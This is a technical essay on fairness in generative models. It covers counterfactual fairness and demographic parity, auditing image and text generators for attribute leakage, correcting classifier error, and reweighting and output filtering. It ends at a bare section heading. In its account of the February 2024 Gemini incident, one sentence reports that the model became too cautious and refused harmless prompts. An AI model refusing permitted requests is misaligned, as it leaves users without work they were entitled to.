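In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue that the two criteria are roughly equivalent. They prove that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity, and that anyone can trivially modify a predictor that satisfies demographic parity to make it counterfactually fair. If the two were fully equivalent, nobody would need a causal model to check counterfactual fairness.

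The first proof assumes that the background b is independent of the sensitive attribute a. A counterfactually fair decision then has the same distribution whichever group one assigns to a person, so averaging over people gives equal rates in each group. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for a model of university admissions without confounding. The result is awkward when every department admits men and women at equal rates but more women apply to the competitive departments. The university as a whole then admits women at a lower rate, which violates demographic parity and therefore counterfactual fairness. One can avoid this verdict by using the path-dependent version of counterfactual fairness and declaring the path through the choice of department fair.

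In their second proof, Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and define its output as the background b. A new predictor returns b. Changing the sensitive attribute a does not affect b, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair in the causal model they have constructed.

Ricardo Silva, who helped write the original definition, rejected the equivalence in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024). He accepts the first result for the simplest causal graph but not in general. For example, Kusner and colleagues discuss a predictor that uses only the race of a child's mother. It is counterfactually fair with respect to the child's race, because the child's race does not influence the mother's, but it violates demographic parity because the two are correlated. Kusner and colleagues respond that the mother's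 race should then also count as a sensitive attribute.

Silva's main objection is to the second result. Suppose each person has two potential test scores, one for each group they could have belonged to, and we observe only one. Both scores follow a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is ρ. A predictor that returns the observed score satisfies demographic parity. If ρ = 1, everyone would have had the same score in the other group, and the predictor is counterfactually fair. If ρ = −1, someone who scored one standard deviation above average would have scored one below in the other group. The flipping generator does the same with noise values in place of people. At ρ = 0.5, a person who scored 1 has a counterfactual score with mean 0.5 and variance 0.75.

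No data can reveal ρ, not even data from an experiment that assigned people to groups at random, because each person would still have only one observed score. Demographic parity therefore implies counterfactual fairness only under strong assumptions about how the two potential outcomes are related. *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024) makes one such assumption, that a person's group and features determine the background exactly. Under this assumption, the individual and distributional readings of the definition are equivalent.

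The disagreement is largely about who gets to choose the causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge an earlier result that a predictor satisfying demographic parity need not be counterfactually fair under a given causal model. They say their setting differs because they can build a causal model of their choice. Silva replies that this confuses a mathematical construct with a real cause. He seems right about predictors, since inventing a world in which a decision would be fair doesn't make it fair to an actual applicant.

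Rosenblatt and Witter also report that two simple methods beat three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness on several datasets. One of the simple methods standardises scores within each group, the same operation Silva uses in his counterexample. Their tests used a relaxed version of counterfactual fairness and checks for statistical independence, so they couldn't detect the problem Silva describes.

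*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still presents the equivalence claim as established, despite the reply. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) show that which group criterion can stand in for counterfactual fairness depends on how the data arose. The substitute is demographic parity when there is measurement error, equalized odds (equal decision rates among people with the same true outcome) when the outcome influenced who entered the dataset, and calibration (a given score implies the same outcome rate in every group) when the predictors influenced who entered.

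*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) redefines the counterfactual so that it keeps a person's inferred latent trait but draws new values for incidental disturbances, such as a noisy neighbour during homework. Counterfactual fairness then reduces to demographic parity among people with the same latent trait. This is easier to work with, but it no longer concerns what would have happened to one person with the same disturbances.

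The second result of Rosenblatt and Witter is much more reasonable for a generator, because the noise z has no meaning outside the model and a developer may define it in any convenient way. Suppose a generator satisfies independence and returns 50% men for every request. The developer can toss a coin to choose the gender, then draw noise until the output for the request shows that gender. If the coin toss counts as part of the noise, rerunning the generator with a new request and the same coin toss preserves the gender. The distribution of outputs for each request does not change. Given a reliable attribute classifier, a developer can therefore always modify a generator that satisfies independence so that it also satisfies fixed-noise invariance of the sensitive attribute, whereas no such repair exists for people.

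### When the association belongs to the request

All of these criteria assume that the sensitive attribute should not depend on the request, but for some requests it should. A user who asks for a pregnant woman has specified the sex, and one who asks for a medieval Viking has specified a time and place that make some appearances far more likely than others. If a developer enforced independence across all requests, generated Vikings would have the same racial mix as the people generated for any other request.

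Google ran into this problem in February 2024. About three weeks after its Gemini chatbot gained the ability to generate images of people, users began posting its pictures of historically white groups with racially diverse members, the South China Morning Post reported. Silicon UK's *Google Restarts Gemini AI’s Image Generation Of People* lists Vikings, the US Founding Fathers and Nazi-era German soldiers among the examples. Critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke", according to Morris (2024) in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. Google paused the generation of images of people on February 22.

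The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, and this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan doesn't describe how Google did the tuning, so we can't determine from his account which technique failed. Google announced in August 2024 that images of people would return with a new model, Imagen 3, initially for paying users and in English (Google's *New in Gemini*).

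Raghavan's examples suggest a workable rule, which is to decide first for which requests y the attribute a should be free to vary, and to require independence only among those. Someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may want a range of people. If the request is for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or specifies a particular historical context, q(a|y) should follow from what the user asked.

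This choice resembles the choice of unfair paths in path-dependent counterfactual fairness. Somebody has to make it by judgement, because mustaches and engineering jobs both appear in the data as correlations with gender. Biology explains most of the first correlation, though a user may still want a picture of a woman with a mustache. A picture of a female engineer is accurate, and the only question is how often to show one. Requests such as "a judge in 1950" are harder, because a historically typical picture would usually show a man, but there were female judges, and the user may not care about typicality.

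### Which shares should the outputs have?

Even when an attribute should vary freely, someone has to choose its distribution. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) discuss equal shares, population statistics and user-set targets as options. They argue that every target is normative, and that developers should declare which one they use so that others can check the outputs against it.

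The argument for equal shares is that they give every group the same visibility and don't reproduce existing inequality. In images from one version of Stable Diffusion, Nizam and Davis found that the two darkest of six skin types made up less than 2% of people in high-status occupations but more than 48% in low-status ones. Equal shares would remove this contrast. They also require no statistics, which helps with prompts such as "a smiling person".

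But equal shares depend on the list of groups. With two groups, white and Asian, each gets half of the images. If we split the Asian group into South Asian and East Asian, each of the three groups gets a third, and the combined Asian share rises to two thirds. Population shares don't have this problem, since the shares of the two subgroups add up to the Asian share. Jalal and colleagues make a related case for proportional representation, which treats individuals equally and therefore represents groups according to their size. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the view that historically oppressed minorities deserve particular attention.

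"Population shares" can mean shares of the general population or of the workforce in each occupation. General population shares are the same for every occupation, so outputs that match them satisfy independence. Dance and colleagues choose this type of target for hair colour. Outputs that match workforce shares are realistic, but the leakage remains. Both targets require a choice of country, because the share of doctors who are Asian is very different in the United States and worldwide.

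Realism is less attractive for some prompts. Nizam and Davis decline to use arrest records as a target for "a person suspected of a crime" or poverty rates for "someone struggling financially", because these figures reflect systemic factors such as policing patterns. They use equal shares of skin types instead. This seems sensible, but the argument is hard to confine to crime and poverty. The racial mix of American doctors also reflects who had access to good schools, yet Nizam and Davis's system accepts occupational statistics as a target. An advocate of population shares needs a reason other than accuracy to treat the two cases differently.

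Letting users choose the target distribution avoids imposing one answer on everybody. A teacher illustrating the present state of medicine might want workforce figures, while a recruiter might want equal shares to encourage applicants. In the system that Nizam and Davis built, a language model looks up the figures and records its sources and a confidence score, though it can still get the figures wrong. They also warn that users could choose targets that exclude groups. A developer still has to pick a default, since many users will type "a doctor" without thinking about the distribution.

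## Measuring how far outputs still depend on the sensitive attribute

Auditing a generator for leakage usually takes five steps:

1. Choose the requests y and how to word them.
2. Generate many samples for each request, keeping settings such as the guidance scale fixed.
3. Label the sensitive attribute of each sample with an attribute classifier.
4. Compute the share of each group for each request, p_gen(a|y).
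5. Compare the shares between requests or with a target distribution.

Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, audited three models with 150 prompts that named an occupation, a place or a surname. They generated 100 images per prompt, had the AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash label the race of each face, and compared each race's share of the images with US census figures. Every prompt asked for a plain ID photo, which makes faces easier to classify, but the results may not hold for other kinds of picture.

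Auditors also have to decide what to do with refusals and with images that the classifier can't label. Suppose a model draws 50 men and 50 women, and the classifier can't label 20 of the women. Dropping those images raises the measured share of men from 50% to 62.5%.

### Measures of association

The generator fitted to the 1,000 portraits returns 16.7% men for "blond" and 64.3% for "not blond". The simplest measure of leakage is the difference between the two shares, here 47.6 percentage points. It is zero if the generator satisfies the independence criterion for these two requests. With 50 requests there are 1,225 pairwise differences, so an auditor has to average them or pick one, such as the largest.

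Mutual information combines any number of groups and requests into one figure:

I(a;y) = Σ_y p(y) Σ_a p(a|y) log₂[p(a|y)/p(a)]

Mutual information measures how much the request reveals about the group. Half of the 1,000 portraits show men, so the uncertainty about gender is 1 bit before the request is known. Once it is known, the uncertainty is 0.650 bit for blond portraits and 0.940 bit for the others, which averages 0.853 bit because 30% are blond. The request therefore reveals 1 − 0.853 = 0.147 bit. This figure depends on how often users make each request. If they ask for blond and non-blond people equally often, it rises to 0.179 bit, even though the generator is the same.

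We can also measure how often someone could correctly guess the sensitive attribute from the request. Suppose both requests are equally common, and we guess "woman" for every blond portrait and "man" for every other one. We are right for 83.3% of the blond portraits and 64.3% of the others, or 73.8% overall. This rate always equals 50% plus half the difference between the two requests' shares of women, so 50% means no association. The measure only works if we guess differently for the two requests. If a generator returned 80% women for both, always guessing "woman" would be right 80% of the time even though there is no association.

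Hu and Li use this measure for text. In one experiment they request positive or negative reviews, and a classifier labels each generated review as being about a restaurant or another business. They then count how often the business type and sentiment are paired as they usually are in the training data.

### Targets, entropy and paired samples

A generator that draws only women scores perfectly on all three measures, so an audit may also need the distance from a target distribution q. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

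TV = ½ Σ_a |p_gen(a|y) − q(a|y)|

The generator fitted to the portraits has a distance from equal shares of 0.333 for "blond" and 0.143 for "not blond". In the audit by Mucher and colleagues, the average distance from census shares was 0.31 for Flux Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. The census shares vary with the prompt, so distances from them don't measure leakage.

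The values of 0.650 and 0.940 bit above are entropies, which measure how evenly the outputs for one request are spread over the groups. Entropy is a poor measure of leakage because it does not depend on which group is in the majority. A generator that returns 20% men for "blond" and 80% men for "not blond" has an entropy of 0.722 bit for both requests, the same as a generator that returns 20% men for both.

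A fixed-noise comparison yields a flip rate, the fraction of pairs in which the sensitive attribute changes. For the generator fitted to the portraits, we can infer from the shares alone only that this flip rate is between 47.6% and 81.0%. *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) shows such pairs from Stable Diffusion for the prompts "A photo with the face of one person" and "A photo with the face of a person". In some pairs, the pose stays the same but the gender changes. Women made up 22.6% of the images for "one person" and 54.8% for "a person", so the gender must change for at least roughly a third of noise values.

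Classification errors can inflate the flip rate. If a classifier mislabels 3% of images, and its errors on the two images of a pair are independent, about 6% of pairs will appear to change even if none does.

Because none of these measures captures how varied the members of each group look, Mucher and colleagues also compared the faces themselves, using vectors from a face-recognition network. In all three models, the faces labelled Black resembled each other more than the faces in other groups did. The models may be drawing a stereotype, although the face-recognition network could also be worse at telling some groups' faces apart.

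### Errors of the attribute classifier

Suppose that 5% of the outputs for a request show the minority group, and that the attribute classifier is right about 90% of the minority and 95% of the majority. The share of images that it labels as minority is

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.045 + 0.0475 = 9.25%.

This is nearly twice the true share, because a small error rate on a large majority produces many false positives. More than half of the images labelled as minority show the majority.

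If we know the classifier's accuracy on each group, we can undo the error. Let t be the true minority share, m the measured share, and s₁ and s₀ the accuracies on the minority and the majority. Then

m = t s₁ + (1 − t)(1 − s₀)

t = (m − (1 − s₀)) / (s₁ − (1 − s₀)) = (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 5%.

Nam and colleagues ran into an error of this size with Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Only 5.03% of the waterbirds are over land, but their classifier's estimate was 8.72%. Its estimate for waterbirds generated by a plain conditional GAN was 5.52%. The GAN therefore seems to produce slightly too many waterbirds over land when compared with the true figure, but far too few when compared with the classifier's estimate for the real pictures. Nam and colleagues judge their generators against that estimate, which is a simple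 way to allow for the classifier's errors.

If the classifier's error rates are the same for both requests, the measured difference in shares is s₁ + s₀ − 1 times the true difference. Such errors therefore make leakage look smaller than it is. With the accuracies above, a true difference of 47.6 points would be measured as 40.5.

Classifier errors that depend on the request are more dangerous, because they can make a generator appear to leak the attribute when it doesn't. Suppose a generator returns 50% men for both requests, but the classifier associates blond hair with women, so it labels 20% of the blond men as women and 20% of the non-blond women as men. The measured share of men is then 40% for "blond" and 60% for "not blond". Correcting for this requires knowing the classifier's accuracy on each group separately for each request.

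Very large gaps are hard to explain by classification error alone. If half the people in the images that Gupta and Brown generated were women, their classifier would have had to label more than half of the women as men to arrive at 76.4% men. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) makes a similar argument about an attractiveness classifier that was wrong about 23% of female faces but only 9% of male ones. Those errors could explain a 13.9-point difference between angry and neutral faces only if they also depended on the emotion.

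### Correcting the error in practice

Teo and colleagues tested how much classification error matters for real generators. They generated about 9,000 faces with each of two GANs, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, and about 2,000 with Stable Diffusion. Crowdworkers labelled all the faces for gender and the GAN faces also for black hair. These labels closely approximated the true share of faces in each group.

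They then drew 30 batches of 400 images from this collection, ran a classifier on each batch and averaged the measured shares. Their estimator, CLEAM (Classifier Error-Aware Measurement), applies the formula for t to this average, using the classifier's accuracies on real photographs. Applying the formula to both ends of the average's 95% confidence interval gives an interval for the true share.

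According to the crowdworkers, 64.2% of the StyleGAN2 faces were women. Four classifiers gave these results:

| Classifier | Accuracy on women / men | Measured share of women | Share after CLEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.7% / 98.3% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 93.2% / 97.6% | 59.6% | 63.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 93.8% / 97.5% | 60.7% | 63.7% |
| VGG-16 | 80.1% / 91.9% | 53.2% | 63.6% |

The average error fell from 8.68% of the true share to 0.90%. For gender in Stable Diffusion's images, Teo and colleagues report a drop from 5.75% to 0.44%. Applying their formula to the published averages gives a corrected error of about 1.2%, which is still a large improvement.

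CLEAM assumes that a classifier is as accurate on generated images as on real ones. This held for the faces used to test it. For example, ResNet-18 correctly classified 94.0% of the women and 98.4% of the men generated by StyleGAN2, almost the same as for real photographs. The assumption may not hold for generators whose images look less like the validation photographs.

The correction is also sensitive to the classifier accuracies used. If the classifier in the 5% example were right about 93% of the majority instead of 95%, the same measured share of 9.25% would imply a true share of 2.7%. CLEAM's confidence interval treats the accuracies as known, so it leaves out this uncertainty.

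Teo and colleagues think their findings cast doubt on earlier work, because two papers reported improvements of 0.32% and 0.75% over a previous method, while the uncorrected measurements in the table are off by at least 4.98%. This comparison overstates the problem somewhat. A classifier with the same error rates on two generators will still measure a higher minority share for the one that produces more of the minority. Sampling error and error rates that differ between generators are a greater threat to such small improvements.

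A more accurate classifier doesn't always give a better estimate, because errors can cancel out. If half the outputs show men, a classifier that labels 80% of each group correctly will give an estimate of 50% men. One that labels all the women and 90% of the men correctly will give 45%. *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues, 2021) found a similar effect in census records, using seven gender classifiers to estimate the gap between men and women in how often a separate model recognised high earners. The true gap was 11.5 points. The least accurate gender classifier, at 82.7%, gave the closest estimate, 12.0 points, while one with 83.8% accuracy gave 20.5.

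### How reliable are labels for race?

Classifiers are less reliable for race than for gender. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested three classifiers on images whose prompts specified both race and gender, such as "a group of three Black women". The labels from two widely used classifiers, FairFace and CLIP, matched the requested race for 95% to 96% of faces and the requested gender for more than 99%. The rates for DeepFace, which Gupta and Brown used, were 88% for race and 93% for gender.

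This test is fairly easy. Faces generated for a requested group may be unusually typical of that group, and the test left out Latino and Middle Eastern people because classifiers often confuse them with other groups. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested classifiers on real photographs in five categories, including Latino, and found that accuracy averaged over the categories was only 80.5% for FairFace and 76.7% for CLIP. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) reports that FairFace frequently labels Hispanic and Middle Eastern faces as Indian.

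The correction for classifier error also works for several groups. It requires measuring how often the classifier assigns each label to each group, then solving a system of linear equations for the groups' true shares of the outputs. If the classifier can barely distinguish two groups, small errors in the measured shares cause large errors in the estimated true shares.

As with gender, a generated face has no true race to compare the label with. Two members of Mucher's team labelled 300 images by hand. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.786 between the two people and averaged 0.715 between them and Gemini. For the Hispanic category, a related measure that covers several raters was only 0.463. Correcting a classifier can make it match a particular group of raters, but other raters may see the same faces differently.

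Human checks are most informative when the raters don't know which result the researchers hope for. *EquiSteer* (2026), which proposes a method for reducing leakage, had two people label 600 images. The raters didn't know which images came from the modified model or what the classifier had predicted, and they could mark an image as uncertain.

### Sampling error

If the true share is p, the share measured in n independent images has a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 50% and n = 100, this is 9.8 percentage points, and the margin for the difference in share between two such requests is 13.9 points. Halving either margin takes four times as many images. Measuring a difference to within 2 points takes about 4,800 images per request.

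Gupta and Brown generated 100 images for each of 80 combinations of occupation and model. In 16 of these, the share of men was within 9.8 points of 50%, so they don't treat the apparent majority as established.

These margins don't account for the choice of prompts. *HoloFair* (2026) does so by repeatedly resampling both the prompts and the images and recomputing the result each time. Gupta and Brown compared five wordings for each occupation and found that the share of men varied between wordings with an average standard deviation of 9.6 to 13.3 points, depending on the model. But they had only 20 images per wording. If the true share is 50%, the share in 20 independent images has a standard deviation of about 11 points by chance alone, so part of this variation is probably noise.

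Mutual information and total variation distance can't be negative, so sampling error tends to push their estimates above zero even for a perfect generator. With 100 images and five equally common groups, the total variation distance from the true shares would average about 0.08. Mucher's averages of 0.31 to 0.45 are far too large to come from sampling error alone.

### Scoring image quality without rewarding leakage

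A method that equalises the shares but ruins the pictures is useless, so audits of such methods also need a quality score. The usual one is the Fréchet Inception distance (FID). A pretrained network turns each image into a vector of features, and FID compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the real (r) and generated (g) vectors:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Lower is better. Intra-FID applies the formula to each request separately, for example by comparing generated blond portraits with real ones.

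FID depends on the group shares as well as on image quality. Suppose one feature is 0 for women and d for men. Men are 5.7% of the real blond portraits, and a debiased generator returns flawless portraits, 50% of them of men. Its FID on this feature is about 0.27d², with 0.20d² from the difference in means and 0.07d² from the difference in standard deviations. A generator that returns equally flawless portraits, 5.7% of them of men, would score zero. FID against the original data therefore penalises a method for removing leakage.

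Nam and colleagues avoid this with a fair Intra-FID, which compares the outputs with a reference set that has the target share of each group. A plain conditional GAN scored 1.86 for "blond" against the original portraits and 13.16 against a reference set with 50% men. The shortage of men doesn't explain the whole increase, since a generator that produced 47% men still scored 11.68. Poor pictures of blond men could account for some of the remaining distance, as could the choice and size of the reference set. Fair Intra-FID scores are therefore only comparable if they use the same reference set.

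Fair Intra-FID still combines image quality and group proportions in one score. Comparing generated blond men only with real blond men would separate the two, but this requires enough real examples, and blond men are rare in CelebA.

### Objections to automatic labels

Many scholars object to software that assigns a gender to people. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, group the arguments into three kinds. First, the software takes away people's authority to say what their gender is, and it harms those it misclassifies. Second, it reinforces norms about what men and women look like. Third, most classifiers offer only two labels, which leaves out nonbinary people.

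Dong and Wang agree that all such labelling is illegitimate to some degree, but argue that the resulting measurements can still be valid. Discrimination against women often depends on how others perceive a person's gender, so perceived gender can be the right thing to measure. They don't think automatic labels can properly measure discrimination against transgender and nonbinary people, and they call for other methods.

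Labelling faces by gender is easier to defend for generated images, because there is no real person to misgender. It still reinforces gender norms, though, and a classifier with only two labels can't detect that a generator never shows androgynous people. The defence doesn't apply to real photographs, which researchers label to measure bias in training data, as Girrbach and colleagues did, or to check a classifier's accuracy.

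Dong and Wang recommend using automatic labels only if the audit has benefits that other methods can't reasonably provide. Auditors should define narrowly what they measure, such as perceived gender in a portrait, and draw conclusions only about groups. Dong and Wang also suggest averaging the classifier's scores instead of converting each score into a label. If a classifier gives each of 100 faces a 70% chance of being a man, counting labels gives 100% men, while averaging scores gives 70%. Averaging helps only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of such faces look like men to human raters.

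Awasthi and colleagues add that a company might later repurpose a classifier built for an audit. They still think preliminary evidence of bias can help secure resources for a more careful study. In the United States, classifying people by race also raises constitutional questions. Mucher and colleagues argue that the constitutional prohibition covers classifying people to distribute benefits or burdens, and that courts have treated classification for investigations differently.

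There is also the technical objection that a classifier trained on biased data, like the one above that mistakes blond men for women, may share the generator's bias. Hu and Li warn about this and train their evaluation classifiers on a large set of texts without the correlation. On balanced test reviews, their evaluation classifier for sentiment was 87% accurate, compared with 83% for one trained on the biased reviews.

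Unbiased training data reduces this problem, but ordinary classification errors remain. In the reviews Hu and Li used for training, the type of business matched the sentiment 90% of the time. In reviews from a plain language model, the measured rate was 78.7%, but the classifier for the type of business was only 85% accurate. If it was equally accurate for both types, the corrected rate is (0.787 − 0.15)/(0.85 − 0.15) = 91%, so the model had reproduced the correlation and the drop to 78.7% came from classifier errors.

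Human ratings do not consistently support this correction. One variant of the language model had a measured rate of 78.9%, but raters who read 100 reviews found a rate of only 73%, so the correction moves the estimate further from theirs. In a parallel experiment with biographies, the correction moves the estimate closer to the raters' figure. The classifier's accuracy on real reviews may not carry over to generated ones.

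### Is unfairness an evaluation problem?

Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, argue that poor evaluation is the root cause of fairness failures in generative models. Researchers use different prompts, settings, classifiers and rules for refusals, so it is hard to tell whether a new method reduces bias or was merely tested under easier conditions.

To illustrate this, they audited one language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with prompts that asked for a description of a job applicant, the continuation of a story, notes on a workplace incident or a personnel memo. Each prompt was about a Christian or Muslim man or woman in one of four occupations. Across 3,200 responses, they counted how often stereotypical keywords appeared for each of the four groups. The highest rate for any group was 6.5% for applicants, 23% for stories, 13% for incidents and 4% for memos. If an auditor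 flags any group above 5%, the model fails for all four groups on stories and for none on memos.

The difference between stories and memos is too large to be due to chance, but the conclusion about memos is less certain. With 200 responses per group and prompt type, a rate of 4% has a margin of error of about 2.7 points. The rule also tests how common stereotypes are, not whether the groups differ. When Vladimirova and colleagues pooled the prompt types, the four groups looked nearly the same. A model also has more opportunity to use stereotypes in a story than in a memo, so both audits could be correct about different uses of the model.

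A generator fitted to the 1,000 portraits produces hair colours that depend on gender because the two are correlated in the portraits, however carefully one measures the result. One could therefore argue that unfairness comes from training data and deployment choices, and that developers should fix those first. Vladimirova and colleagues reply that nobody can tell whether such fixes work without reproducible measurements. That is a good argument for better evaluation, but it doesn't show that evaluation is the source of the problem.

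Their practical proposal, that every claim about a model's fairness should come with a "Fairness Card", is more convincing. The card would list the prompts and paraphrases, the sampling settings and seeds, the number of samples, the groups, the scoring method and the treatment of refusals. They answer the objection that this would become a box-ticking exercise by saying that the card standardises what researchers disclose without imposing a definition of fairness. They acknowledge that developers could still choose prompts that make their model look fairer, and that outsiders can't fully reproduce an audit of a commercial system that changes without notice.

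## Rebalancing the training data and filtering the outputs

A generator trained on the 1,000 portraits reproduces the link between blond hair and gender because few of the portraits show blond men. A developer can give each blond man more weight during training, or leave the model unchanged and discard some of the blond women it generates. Both approaches require knowing how far the current shares are from the target, and both become inefficient when blond men are very rare.

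### Weights that remove the association

Suppose we want the requested attribute y and the sensitive attribute a to be independent, with everything else as it is in the data. The training examples would then follow

p*(x,y,a) = p(x|y,a) p(y) p(a),

but in fact they follow

p(x,y,a) = p(x|y,a) p(y,a).

Dividing the first by the second gives the density ratio p(a)/p(a|y) from the earlier worked example, which we can also write as

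r(y,a) = p(y) p(a) / p(y,a).

The factor p(x|y,a) cancels, so a portrait's weight r depends only on its two labels. Training minimises the average loss over the examples, and multiplying each example's loss by r turns this average into the average loss under p*. For blond men, p(y)p(a) is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and p(y,a) is 0.05, so the weight is 0.15 / 0.05 = 3.

| Group | Portraits | Weight | Total weight |
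|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 250 | 0.6 | 150 |
| Blond men | 50 | 3 | 150 |
| Other women | 250 | 1.4 | 350 |
| Other men | 450 | 0.78 | 350 |

Men now have half of the weight for each request, and blond people still have 30% of the weight overall. Drawing training examples with probability proportional to r has the same effect on average as multiplying their losses by r.

The weights make training noisier, because 50 portraits now supply half of what the model learns about blond people. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σr)²/Σr², which is 300²/540, or about 167, for the 300 blond portraits. In CelebA, where each blond man needs a weight of about 7, the 24,267 blond portraits have an effective sample size of about 7,000. A random batch of 32 CelebA portraits contains a blond man only about a quarter of the time, so the loss jumps whenever one appears.

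A common remedy is clipping, which caps the weights at some maximum but brings back part of the leakage. If we cap the weights in the table at 1.9, the blond men have a total weight of 95 and the blond women 150, so a generator that receives only y will return 95/245 = 38.8% men for "blond". With the same cap on CelebA, about 16% of the blonds would be men, instead of the 42% that independence requires.

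### Weights without attribute labels

Often nobody has labelled the sensitive attribute, so p(y,a) is unknown. In *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019) addressed this problem and brought importance weights into fair image generation. Their method uses a small, unlabelled reference set of images in which the groups have the target shares. They credit Kamiran and Calders (2012) with using reweighting to remove discrimination from classifiers.

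They train a classifier to tell reference images from images in the large biased set. If c(x) is the probability that it assigns to the reference set, and the two sets are the same size, the weight is

r(x) = c(x) / (1 − c(x)).

Suppose men are 10% of the biased set and 50% of the reference set, and look the same in both. Images of men are five times as common in the reference set, so the best possible classifier assigns each one c = 5/6, which gives it a weight of 5. An image of a woman gets c = 0.36 and a weight of 0.56. The classifier recovers the right weights without gender labels.

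Choi and colleagues tested this with BigGAN on CelebA portraits, 90% of which showed women. Weighting the training examples reduced the distance between the generated and reference shares by an average of 49% compared with unweighted training. Training on the reference set alone produced no recognisable faces. Choi and colleagues warn that images within an upweighted group may become less varied, since the model learns that group from few examples.

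Their generators were unconditional, so a user could not request a particular kind of image. Nam and colleagues extended the method to a conditional BigGAN and set a target of 50% men among the blond people it generated. The share of men rose from 3.97% to only 18.34%.

Such shortfalls may occur partly because the classifier becomes overconfident. *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models From Biased Dataset* (Kim, Na and colleagues, 2024) applied the same kind of weights to diffusion models. In an experiment where 80% of the faces were female, more than three quarters of the images in the biased set received weights below 0.01. The model therefore learned almost entirely from the small reference set.

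Their solution uses the noise that diffusion training already adds. Noise makes the two sets of images more alike, so the density ratio is easier to estimate accurately for noisy images than for clean ones. They estimate a separate ratio r_t for each noise level t. In a two-dimensional toy example, this reduced the total error over all noise levels to 39.1% of the error from using the clean ratio at every level.

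But weighting by r_t doesn't remove the bias by itself. The network sees the noisy image x_t and has to make the best prediction for that input. A weight that depends only on x_t and t multiplies the loss for that input by a constant, which leaves the best prediction where it was. Kim and colleagues therefore also change what the network has to predict. A diffusion model can be described by its score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable, and they add the correction

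∇ log r_t(x_t) = ∇ log p_ref,t(x_t) − ∇ log p_bias,t(x_t),

which points away from images typical of the biased set and towards images typical of the reference set.

Their ablation fits this explanation. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, they made some classes rare and used a reference set 5% as large as the biased one. The FID was 12.99 with neither change, 13.27 with the weights alone, 11.62 with the correction alone and 11.51 with both. On CelebA, they aimed for a 25% share for each of four groups defined by gender and black hair. The largest group, women without black hair, made up 42.8% of the images after ordinary training, 34.6% with fixed weights and 31.0% with their method.

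### Filtering what the generator produces

Rejection sampling changes the shares without changing the model. We generate an image for request y, read off its group a, and keep it with probability

(1/M) × q(a|y) / p_gen(a|y),

where q is the target distribution and M is the largest value of the ratio q/p_gen. The generator fitted to the portraits returns one blond man for every five blond women. For equal shares, the ratios are 3 for men and 0.6 for women, so M is 3, and we keep every blond man and one blond woman in five. Out of 300 images, this leaves 50 men and 50 women and discards the other 200.

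Filtering always keeps a fraction 1/M of the images. For the BigGAN that produced 3.97% men, M is 12.6, so each usable image takes between 12 and 13 attempts on average. If the generator never produces a blond man, filtering will not help.

The filter also depends on the attribute classifier. In the earlier example, the minority is 5% of the outputs, and the classifier is right about 90% of the minority and 95% of the majority. If the minority is men among generated blonds, a filter that keeps equal numbers of each label will produce only 24.6% men, although 50% of the images it keeps are labeled as men. If training had first raised the share of men to 20%, the same filter would produce 42%. This is a good reason to combine filtering with rebalancing, in addition to the saving in computation.

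Users of commercial models usually can't retrain them and don't know p_gen(a|y). *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing* (Jiang, Austern and colleagues, 2026) presents filters for this situation. To obtain m images, the basic algorithm first draws a list of m groups from the target distribution, then queries the model until it has enough images from each group to fill the list. For a single image, this is the same as tossing a coin for the gender and then drawing noise until the model generates an image of that gender.

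With the portrait generator, a single image takes an average of six queries if the coin flip selects a blond man and 1.2 if it selects a blond woman, or 3.6 overall. Larger orders need fewer queries per image, because women generated during the search for men can fill other places on the list. The average approaches three queries per image, the same as for rejection sampling when the shares are known. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for large m, no algorithm that matches the target exactly without knowing the shares can do appreciably better. They also give a version that uses fewer queries and lets the user choose how far the result may be from the target.

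They tested their filters on three image generators (HiDream-O1-Image, Qwen-Image-2512 and Flux-2-dev) and a language model, GPT-5.5, and report better agreement with the targets. By design, the filters don't change the distribution within each group, so if a model draws blond men only as surfers, all the blond men in the filtered images will be surfers too.

### Choosing the noise instead of discarding images

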